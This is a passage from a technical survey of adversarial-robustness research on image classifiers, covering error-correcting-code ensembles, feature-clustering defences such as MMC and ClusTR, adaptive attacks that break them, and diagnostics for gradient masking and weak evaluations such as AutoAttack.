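Philippon and Gagné replied to these attacks in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023). They accepted that Tramèr and colleagues had broken the earlier design, but thought its networks shared too many layers. When several bits depend on the same early layers, a perturbation that corrupts those layers can flip all of the bits at once. They therefore trained a completely separate network for each bit. They also chose random codewords with minimum distances between the rows and between the columns, and wrote a decoder without the unstable logarithms.

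They ran PGD for 200 steps with three modifications based on the work of Tramèr and colleagues. They replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, removed the tanh, and saved the last successful perturbation instead of the final one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most effective attack for each norm, with budgets of 0.031 in L∞ and 1.0 in L2.

| Model | Clean | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
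| 16 ordinary networks that vote | 90.9 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 16-bit code, four bits share early layers | 88.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 16-bit code, two bits share early layers | 87.5 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 16-bit code, no sharing | 85.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| 32-bit code, no sharing | 86.6 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 64-bit code, no sharing | 87.5 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

Independence clearly mattered. Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits each attack flipped. With shared layers, the count most often equalled the minimum distance between codewords, as if the attack had changed the output into another codeword. With separate networks, it was more often close to the smallest number of flips that could cause an error. One would expect this if the bits' boundaries lie in different places in the space of images.

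With separate networks, accuracy under attack fell in both norms when the codewords were lengthened from 16 to 64 bits, even though the minimum distance between them rose from 8 to 32. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the columns, which were harder to keep distinct in the longer codes.

Details of the individual attacks also had large effects. On the 16-bit code with separate networks, ordinary PGD left 41.1% accuracy, and saving successes along the way reduced this to 26.4%. For about 15% of the images, PGD had found an adversarial example but did not end on one. Removing the tanh sometimes made an attack weaker. On the 64-bit code with four bits sharing layers, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 31.3% to 45.4% without the tanh. The conflict between logits and consistency could explain this, since without the tanh the attack can improve its objective by inflating logits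 that are already far past zero. With the margin loss, accuracy was about 6% with or without the tanh.

Philippon and Gagné then added adversarial training. An attack on a whole ensemble needs to fool only some of its classifiers, so the others learn little from the resulting images. They therefore trained each classifier on adversarial examples made against it alone. With two PGD steps per training image, accuracy was 80.7% on clean images and 41.6% under attack. Five steps lowered clean accuracy to 75.2% and raised accuracy under attack to 44.2%. Training on examples made against the whole ensemble never gave more than 36.4% under attack.

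A good deal of the accuracy survived, but it isn't clear that the code accounts for the last set of figures. In 2017, the single adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at almost the same perturbation budget. The sixteen networks with a code did no better, although the architectures and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison.

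The figures are also upper bounds, and probably loose ones. Philippon and Gagné list neither multi-targeting nor random restarts among their attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had used both to reduce a related defence's accuracy from under 20% to under 5%. Multi-targeting should be especially useful against separate networks, because each wrong class requires flipping a different set of bits, and for a given image some sets will be much easier to flip than others. Philippon and Gagné also report only the most effective attack for each model, so an image counts as robust if it withstood that attack, even if another attack broke it.

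Their check for gradient masking gave a better result than Verma and Swami's, with accuracy falling to about zero at an L∞ budget of 0.08 rather than somewhere above 0.5. This makes severe masking unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the attack had converged at 0.031.

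## Defences that cluster features by class, and attacks on them

A clustering defence shapes the features inside a network instead of its final outputs. Training pulls the features of each class together and, in most designs, pushes different classes apart. Let $g(x)$ be the features of an image $x$, and let $\mu_i$ be the class centre of class $i$, the point around which its features gather. The simplest designs choose the class with the nearest centre:

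$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\min_i \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

Other designs use the labels of nearby training images, or pass the clustered features to an ordinary linear layer. In every case, the designers expect a small change to an image to leave its features inside the right cluster.

### Centres and codewords

Codewords usually consist of 1s and −1s that the designer fixes before training, whereas a class centre can have any coordinates and may move during training. This matters little to an attacker who has the weights, because they can read off or estimate the centres as easily as a codebook. If the designer fixes the centres in advance, they are effectively codewords. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this similarity when they attacked defences of both types.

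Centres and codewords can also coincide without anyone planning it. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli insert a linear layer with output $z$ just before the final layer and train the network to minimise

$$-\log p_y + \gamma \|z\|_2^2$$

The cross-entropy term keeps the classes separable, while the penalty pulls every $z$ towards the origin. When $\gamma$ is large, all the images of a class end up at almost exactly the same point, which Sbailò and Ghiringhelli call latent point collapse. In their experiments, each coordinate of $z$ took one of two values, placed symmetrically about zero, so each class was at a corner of a hypercube and, up to a scaling factor, had a codeword of 1s and −1s. They have no proof that this must happen, but where it does, an attacker can recover the codebook from the signs of each class's average features and then attack the codewords as before.

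### How designers form the clusters

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the centres before training and place them as far apart as possible. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss then only has to pull each image's features towards the centre of its class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|g(x) - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

Pang and colleagues start their case for robustness from a problem with softmax cross-entropy. This loss depends only on differences between logits, so training can keep lowering it by moving features further out, which leaves them thinly spread. Earlier research had suggested that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. Since Pang and colleagues can't add images, they pack the features of the existing ones more densely, hoping that each region of feature space will then hold enough examples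 to learn from. The step from features to images is weak, because packing the training images' features closer together gives the network no new information about the altered images an attacker might choose.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, learn the centres together with the weights. For $k$ classes, their Prototype Conformity Loss for one image is

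$$\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|g(x)-\mu_j\|_2 + \|\mu_y-\mu_j\|_2\Big)$$

The first term pulls the features towards the correct centre. The sum pushes the features away from the other centres and pushes the centres away from one another. Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy at several depths in the network.

Within the perturbation budget, an attacker can reach a set of features from each image. One argument for clustering features by class is that a margin between classes of more than twice the radius of these sets guarantees robustness, because the reachable sets for different classes then don't overlap. That may be true, but the loss doesn't measure the radius. It uses only clean images, so training can widen the margin while the radius grows just as fast.

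Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) fix the centres at the corners of a simplex, where every class is equally far from every other. Their Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss compares whole distributions instead of single images. Let $m_i$ and $S_i$ be the mean and covariance of class $i$'s features in a training batch, and let the target be a Gaussian centred on $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The core of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

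$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|m_i-\mu_i\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}(S_i)}{\sigma^2} - d + \log\frac{\sigma^{2d}}{\det S_i}\right)$$

Lowering the loss moves the mean of the class's features to its corner and gives the cluster the desired spread. This is supposed to make the classifier robust because no class has an especially close neighbour, so the attacker has no short path into a wrong class. That holds for distances between features, but the attacker needs only a small change to the image, and a small change to the image can still move its features a long way.

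ClusTR, the defence that Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, proposed, first trains a network normally and then fine-tunes it with a clustering loss called the Magnet Loss. With one centre per class, the loss for an image is

$$\max\left(0,\; \alpha + \frac{\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\|g(x)-\mu_j\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between features and their own centre. The logarithm is roughly the negative of the scaled squared distance to the nearest wrong centre. The loss therefore reaches zero once that centre is farther away than the correct one by a margin of $\alpha$. In practice they give each class two centres and recompute them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, after every pass through the data.

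### What the distance between clusters guarantees

Alfarra and colleagues also prove a bound, which makes the case for clustering more precise than the others do. It depends on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the features can change: if the image moves by some distance, the features move by at most $L$ times that distance. Let $\mu_1$ be the centre nearest to the image's features and $\mu_2$ the next nearest. No perturbation can change the label if

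$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\|g(x)-\mu_2\|_2^2 - \|g(x)-\mu_1\|_2^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the features to the plane halfway between the two centres, divided by $L$ to convert it into a distance in the image.

Suppose the centres are 10 apart and the features lie exactly on the correct centre. The distance to the plane is 100/20 = 5. If $L$ is 2, the attacker must change the image by at least 2.5 in L2. If $L$ is 200, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.025, a twentieth of the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

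Clustering increases the numerator but does not by itself limit $L$. As with well-separated codewords, a wider gap does not help if the network becomes proportionally steeper. Alfarra and colleagues calculated certified accuracy from their bound only for a small network on synthetic two-class data, where they could estimate $L$ tightly. On real images, they tested robustness by running attacks.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, from November 2026, tries to control $L$ during training. For each training image $x$, the method adds random noise to get a neighbour $x'$ and penalises the network if the features move too far:

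$$\max\big(0,\; \|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2 - L^2\|x-x'\|_2^2\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, with a target $L$ of 0.032, 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded this limit. On average, the features moved by 0.081 times the change in the image, about 2.5 times the target. The paper therefore presents the defence's robustness as empirical, not certified.

The true constant could be far larger than that average, because random noise rarely points in the direction that moves the features most. Suppose a network responds to only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. Typical random noise would move its features about 55 times less than a change of the same length in that direction. An attacker with access to gradients can find that direction.

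### Attacking the centres directly

For a classifier that picks the nearest centre, the informed attack follows from the rule that assigns the label. The attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and uses PGD to minimise

$$\|g(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

within the perturbation budget, then repeats this for each of the other wrong classes. As with codewords, a small enough distance to the target guarantees success, but the label may change earlier, so the attacker should check it at every step.

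A standard attack treats the negative distances from an image's features to the class centres as logits, applies softmax and maximises cross-entropy. Suppose a defence with ten classes spaces its centres evenly on a sphere of radius 10 and uses negative squared distances as logits. An image whose features lie on the correct centre then has one logit of 0 and nine of about −222. Softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-96}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. The squared distance to a wrong centre, by contrast, has a gradient of length 30 with respect to the features.

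Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MMC defence in 2020, with the largest logit usually near 0 and the rest near −200. A standard attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and dividing the logits by a large constant reduced it further to 18%. They found it worrying that this helped the attack at all, since dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change any label. When they instead targeted each centre directly, accuracy fell below 0.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

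Pang and colleagues write that they modified their attacks for the defence and that robustness improved "even under strong adaptive attacks", but Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included no analysis of adaptive attacks. Either way, the original attacks failed to find adversarial examples for a large share of the images.

An attacker shouldn't just reverse the sign of the whole defence objective, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. With the Prototype Conformity Loss, for example, the distances between centres are constant when only the image can change, so maximising the loss means maximising the distance to the correct centre minus the *average* distance to the wrong ones. But the label depends on the *nearest* centre. If the correct centre is at (0, 0) and two wrong centres are at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), features at (2.2, 0) get a wrong label, and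 this difference is 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8. Features at (0, 5) keep the correct label, but the difference is higher, at 5 − 6.4 = −1.4, so the attacker would prefer them. The same inconsistency affected attacks on codewords, and targeting one centre at a time avoids it.

Loss terms that have no effect on the label can weaken an attack even more. In preliminary experiments for *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, the attack maximised a loss that included the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was. In the final experiments, the attack maximised only the classification part of the loss, and the paper warns other researchers about the mistake.

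### Independent tests of two clustering defences

Croce and Hein retested the MMC defence and Prototype Conformity Loss in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Prototype Conformity Loss | MMC | MMC with adversarial training |
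|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.16 | 93.52 | 80.89 |
| PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy | 8.16 | 89.48 | 57.07 |
| The same, targeted, on logit differences | 1.13 | 0.00 | 43.50 |
| FAB, targeted | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.06 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 35.82 | 49.73 |
| All four together | 0.28 | 0.00 | 43.48 |
| Originally reported | 32.32 | 31.4 | 55.0 |

The MMC column shows how misleading cross-entropy can be. An attack with full access to the gradients left accuracy at 89.48%, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced it to 35.82%. More information should help an attacker, so this reversal is strong evidence of gradient masking.

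The targeted attack on logit differences broke MMC completely, even though Croce and Hein hadn't adapted it to the defence. It worked because MMC computes its logits from distances to the class centres, so raising the target's logit above the correct one means bringing the features closer to the target's centre than to the correct centre. AutoAttack therefore already included an attack on the centres. Tramèr and colleagues had left readers to determine whether PGD on a margin between logits could bring the defence's accuracy close to 0%. Croce and Hein showed that it could, reducing accuracy to 0.49% with the untargeted version and to 0% with the targeted one.

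Prototype Conformity Loss failed differently. Even the cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy to 8.16%, compared with the 32.32% that Croce and Hein list as the original result. The original attack therefore seems to have fallen short more because it searched poorly than because it optimised the wrong objective. Mustafa and colleagues report 46.7% in their introduction, under PGD at a budget of 0.03. The budgets are too similar to explain the difference, so that figure probably belongs to another version of the model, and the 0.28% accuracy that Croce and Hein report doesn't directly refute it.

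### When there are no centres to attack

If a defence has no centres, an attacker can aim at the features of a real image instead. Feature matching takes a clean image $x_t$ from a wrong class and minimises

$$\|g(x')-g(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier, which scores how well each class explains an image. The defence built its CIFAR-10 classifier on features from a VGG network, a common image classifier, and used a detector to reject suspicious inputs. Attacking the detector's statistic directly was slow and didn't work. Matching the defence's internal outputs to those of an image from another class succeeded on 99% of images, and simply matching the VGG features succeeded on all of them.

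Feature matching is well suited to attacking defences with detectors. If the altered image has the same features as an image of an ordinary dog, any later check that relies on those features will treat it as an ordinary dog. An evaluator should try several target images $x_t$, since the features of some dog images will be much easier to match from a particular cat image than others. The LOTS attack on codewords avoided choosing a single target by averaging the features of many target images, but such an average may not match the features of any real image.

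Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, leaves the network's training unchanged and replaces the way it assigns a label:

1. At several layers, the system finds the $k$ training images whose features are closest to those of the new image.
2. For each possible class, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all the layers, have a different label.
3. It compares this count with the counts for a set of held-out images whose labels are known.
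4. It chooses the class whose count looks most typical, and reports low credibility if no class fits well.

The argument for robustness is that an adversarial example may look like a dog at the last layer while its neighbours at earlier layers are still cats. The system can use this mismatch between layers as a sign that something is wrong.

The number of neighbours is difficult to optimise with gradients because it changes only when a training image enters or leaves the nearest $k$, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Feature matching avoids this problem. If the attacker could match an early layer exactly, every later layer would match too, because the network computes them from it. But early features stay close to the pixels, so matching them well with a small perturbation is hard.

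An attacker can also replace the count with a smooth function. Let $\eta$ be the distance from the image's features to the $k$-th neighbour. The attacker maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, s\big(\eta - \|g(x')-g(x_i)\|_2\big), \qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-au}}$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for training images of the target class, −1 for those of the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose $\eta$ is 5, $a$ is 2 and three dogs lie at distances 4.5, 5.5 and 8. The true count is one dog. The smooth version counts them as 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, so the attacker gets credit for moving towards the second dog before it becomes a neighbour. The third contributes almost nothing, which is sensible because it is too far away to reach soon. For several layers, the attacker adds up one such sum per layer.

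Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) used a sigmoid of this sort in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. They found their attack moderately stronger than simple attacks on an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and much stronger than other attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbours. Disagreement between layers therefore protected the system less than earlier tests had suggested. They describe the method as a heuristic, so an image may still have an adversarial example nearby even if the attack finds none.

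LAFEAT, an attack that Yu, Gao and Xu published in 2021, exploits a network's hidden layers and can be used against any type of defence. The attacker freezes the defended network's weights and trains a small linear classifier on the features from each of several hidden layers. PGD then follows the gradient of a loss that combines the losses from these classifiers and from the network's real output. The extra classifiers only guide the search, and the attack counts as a success only if the defended network itself gives a wrong label. Yu and colleagues found that hidden features in some supposedly robust networks were surprisingly easy to attack, and that using them made LAFEAT stronger than the best existing attacks across a range of defences. A clustering defence that organises several hidden layers by class, as Prototype Conformity Loss does, should make such classifiers easy to train.

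### Whether clustering helps adversarial training

Clustering on its own has done badly against informed attackers, but designers often combine it with adversarial training. Alfarra and colleagues report the largest gains from this combination. They used QTRADES, a form of adversarial training that takes little computation because it makes each training example with a single gradient step. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under 100 steps of PGD with ten random starts at a budget of 8/255.

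| Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 |
| Magnet Loss alone | 83.14 | 22.54 |
| ClusTR | 87.34 | 47.76 |
| QTRADES alone | 81.07 | 43.42 |
| TRADES, a full form of adversarial training | 84.92 | 56.43 |
| ClusTR with QTRADES | 91.03 | 74.04 |

Alfarra and colleagues then adapted the attack to maximise the Magnet Loss instead of cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 74.04% to 66.52%, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from 84.75% to 78.79%. They call these drops rather marginal, because adaptive attacks had reduced the accuracy of other defences to near zero.

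There are good reasons to doubt that 66.52% is near the true figure. It would have nearly matched the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021, even though the network was small and its adversarial training took only one gradient step per example. The Magnet Loss is also a flawed attack objective, because its outer maximum makes it exactly zero for any image whose features satisfy the margin $\alpha$, which Alfarra and colleagues set to 12.5 for this model. If the attack kept that maximum, it had no gradient on the images that the network classified most securely, unless a random start landed outside the flat region. Removing the maximum would fix this and leave something close to a proper margin between the correct centre and the nearest wrong one. Targeting each centre in turn would be a further test.

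Alfarra and colleagues explicitly decline to claim robustness beyond PGD attacks, so the 31-point gain over QTRADES alone can't be taken as a measure of what clustering adds.

The original papers reported 55.0% accuracy under attack for MMC with adversarial training and 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so clustering appeared to add about eight percentage points. When Croce and Hein tested both with AutoAttack, the figures were 43.48% and 44.04%, so the apparent gain had come from weaker testing. The MMC network was smaller, so clustering may have made up for some lost capacity, although Croce and Hein didn't find that larger networks were reliably more robust.

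A method by Mao and colleagues (2019) did better on the same test. It combines adversarial training with a triplet loss, which draws an image's features towards those of another image in its class and away from those of an image in a different class. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.41%, compared with a reported 50.03%. The AutoAttack figure is 3.4 points higher than that of the network by Mądry and colleagues, which had the same architecture, but an adversarially trained network from a public software library, with a different architecture and no clustering loss, scored 49.25%. Differences in accuracy due to how people carry out adversarial training are therefore at least as large as the gain, and only a comparison that changes nothing except the clustering loss could isolate its effect.

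*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) took up the combination again. The method learns each class's centre from clean images and trains the network to align the features of adversarial images with it. The paper tests this with PGD and AutoAttack and reports small improvements in accuracy over other defences, such as 2.7% under L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and 1.07% under L2 perturbations on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Gains of this size are much more believable than ClusTR's. AutoAttack would also have tested the centres fairly directly if the network's scores are distances to them, as they were for MMC.

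### Newer defences without adversarial training

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli claim a far larger improvement in the 2025 version of their paper on latent point collapse. They measured robustness with DeepFool, a standard attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the change needed was 1.3% of the image's L2 norm for an ordinary network and 73.1% for one with the penalty and a narrow linear layer. Clean accuracy was almost the same.

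Those numbers are hard to believe. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, 73.1% of the norm is an L2 distance of roughly 10 if the pixel values were normalised first and roughly 22 if they weren't, whereas the usual budget is 0.5. Replacing the whole image with the dataset's average colour is a change of about 14, so the network would apparently resist changes about as large as erasing the picture.

The way DeepFool works suggests an explanation. It treats the scores as changing at a constant rate, divides the gap between two scores by the slope at the current image, and steps that far. If all the images of a class give almost the same features, the slope near an image is probably close to zero, which makes the step very large. Take the one-dimensional network from the section on codes, with output $\tanh(500x)$ and a cat at $x = 0.02$. The boundary is 0.02 away, but the output is about 1 and the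 slope is about 0.000004, so DeepFool would step about 240,000 units. It would land on the dog side and return that distance as the change needed.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also found a correlation of 0.97 between robustness on CIFAR-10 and how well a network separates its classes, and they attribute the robustness to the separation. An attack that overshoots would produce the same correlation, because tighter clusters mean flatter slopes. Running PGD on the logits at a budget of 0.5, or searching back from DeepFool's result towards the original image, would quickly show which explanation is right.

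The November 2026 paper on Lipschitz training used better attacks and reached more modest results. It ran FGSM, PGD and C&W. For the nearest-centre networks, the attack objective compared the distance to the correct centre with the distance to the nearest wrong one. On MNIST, combining centres with Lipschitz training kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.2, while all the networks without the Lipschitz constraint fell to near zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had kept 88.5% under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3.

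On CIFAR-10, the constraint helped at small L∞ budgets but made no difference under C&W, where the average L2 change needed to alter a label was 0.194 with or without it. These results may slightly overstate robustness, since PGD used a single random start and the paper doesn't describe targeting each centre in turn.

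## How to tell whether an informed attack is strong enough

An attacker who knows a defence's codebook or class centres can still mount a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defences came with an adaptive attack in 2017, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the team broke all thirteen defences it examined that year.

When an attack fails on an image, either the network is robust there or something is wrong with the attack. There are three common faults:

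- The attack objective doesn't match the rule by which the defence assigns labels, so the attacker can improve the objective without getting any closer to a wrong label.
- The defence masks its gradients, so following them leads nowhere useful.
- The search stopped too early, before it reached an adversarial example that it could have found.

The images that survive the attack usually give some idea of what was wrong with it. For each one, an evaluator can record the attack objective at every step, along with the margin by which the complete defence still scores the correct class above the others.

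| What happens on the surviving images | Likely fault | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The objective improves but the margin doesn't shrink | Wrong objective | Derive the objective from the decision rule |
| Neither changes much | Masked gradients | Find the operation that spoils the gradient |
| Both are still improving at the last step | Early stopping | Step size, number of steps, number of starts |

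Neither number changes much on a truly robust image either, so evaluators need separate ways to recognise masking.

### Masked gradients

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are no use for finding them. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defence's design can cause this, and a remedy for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or it may be numerically unstable, as the error-correcting ensemble was. The remedy is BPDA, whose smooth substitute should be used only to compute gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

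*Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the defence, so a gradient computed from a single sample can point the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) fixes this by averaging the gradient over many samples.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* often occur when a defence runs an optimisation loop on every input, for example to replace an image with the most similar "typical" image. To avoid differentiating through the loop, the attacker can write the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images the loop would leave unchanged, and search over $z$ instead.

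With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues reduced six of the seven masked defences from ICLR 2018 to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, which they tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The other two defences in their study showed no sign of masking. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept only 15% at about half that budget, so a defence with good gradients is easier to evaluate but not necessarily robust.

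### Signs of masking

The simplest test is to raise the budget until the attack should always succeed. At an L∞ budget of 1, an attacker can replace an image with any other image, so true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which gets only one label, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy is above these limits, as it was for the error-correcting ensemble at nearly 40%, the attack must have missed adversarial examples. An attack that passes this test can still miss most of the adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255.

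Another sign that an attack is too weak is that it takes many steps but does worse than a one-step attack. Suppose that an attacker can raise one pixel by up to 8 levels, that the loss has a small peak at 2 and a dip at 4, and that the label changes at 7. PGD with steps of 1 climbs to the peak at 2 and stays near it. FGSM takes a single step to 8, which changes the label. A many-step attack uses more information and tries more points, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.

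An attack that uses gradients should lower accuracy at least as much as one that doesn't. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Croce and Hein tested the defence on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. FAB, which uses gradients, left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. A targeted version of PGD, which also uses gradients, lowered it to 32.34%, but Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, lowered it to 20.44%. The original evaluation had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

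Athalye and colleagues list two more signs. Randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, and a significantly larger budget should give a significantly higher success rate.

A small reversal isn't much cause for alarm, however. Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy of the four attacks in AutoAttack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. One of these has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient attack, so the gradients were slightly misleading even though the robustness was real. All four attacks together brought it to 93.96%, which leaves only 0.64 percentage points in doubt. Evaluators can rarely check an attack this directly, because most defences have no useful proven bound.

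### Stopping too early: the ensemble-diversity defence

The ensemble-diversity defence proposed by Pang and others in 2019 averages the class probabilities of several networks. Its training objective adds terms to the usual cross-entropy that reward an uncertain average and disagreement between the networks about the *wrong* classes. If a perturbation pushes one network from cat towards dog, the others should move towards something else, so fooling them all at once should be harder.

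Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that would mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. But the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%). PGD also did worse than the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which is the same attack without the random start. The original evaluation ran both attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

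Those settings are flawed because ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ can move a pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. BIM starts at the original image, so a pixel can just reach the edge of its permitted range if its gradient never changes sign. After a random start, the edge that the pixel needs to reach may be up to $2\varepsilon$ away. On average, half the pixels start more than $\varepsilon$ from that edge and can't reach it in ten steps. This probably explains why the random start made the attack worse.

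Tramèr and colleagues then improved the attack on the released CIFAR-10 ensemble one change at a time, at a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps of 0.001 | 48.4 |
| Step size three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs on each image | 7 |
| Brendel & Bethge (B&B) attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| B&B repeated a few times on the images still left | 0 |

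Increasing the step size lowered accuracy by 22 points, more than any other change, and needed no extra computation. Ten steps of 0.003 can cover 0.03, enough to cross the whole permitted range.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that PGD had converged because going beyond 250 steps made no difference. But it had converged at 10% on a network that they later broke completely. Convergence shows only that more steps of the same search won't help, and the search may still have missed adversarial examples.

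The B&B attack found adversarial examples that PGD had missed because it searches from the opposite direction. PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards, whereas B&B starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, here one with a perturbation of up to 0.15, and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels back towards the original. The original evaluation had also used several attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and a version with momentum) are so alike that if one fails, the others probably will too.

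The problem hasn't gone away. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation.

An attack can be strong enough despite a known flaw. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another ensemble, EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result, although they knew this wasn't a consistent objective, because two networks can outvote a third however confident it is. After 100 steps, accuracy was 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, compared with a reported 13.5% at the larger budget of 0.1. Accuracy was already so low that a better objective couldn't have changed the conclusion.

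### What AutoAttack automates

Choosing a step size by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose it automatically. In a run of 100 steps, it works as follows:

1. Start with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the permitted range.
2. Review progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. At each review, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last review improved the objective. Also halve it if the best value hasn't improved since the last review and the step size didn't change then.
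4. After each halving, return to the best image found so far.

They also replaced cross-entropy with an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (8, 5, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, as it can for clustering defences with widely spaced logits. The ratio that would cancel Random Logit Scaling works in the same way.

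One CIFAR-10 network tested had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy. With targeted DLR, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made the PGD result much more accurate. Whether a network's gradients are masked therefore depends partly on the objective the attacker differentiates. However, DLR can't fully overcome gradient masking in a code-based defence, because tanh shrinks each bit's gradient by a different factor, and dividing the class scores by a common number doesn't undo that.

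Croce and Hein compared six versions of fixed-step PGD with APGD on 43 networks. For the best fixed-step version, changing the objective from cross-entropy to the margin between logits lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%. Changing from fixed steps to APGD lowered it by one to two percentage points, depending on the objective. As with the error-correcting ensemble, the objective mattered more than the details of the search.

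AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, targeted FAB and Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Across 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 200 steps of PGD with 180 restarts.

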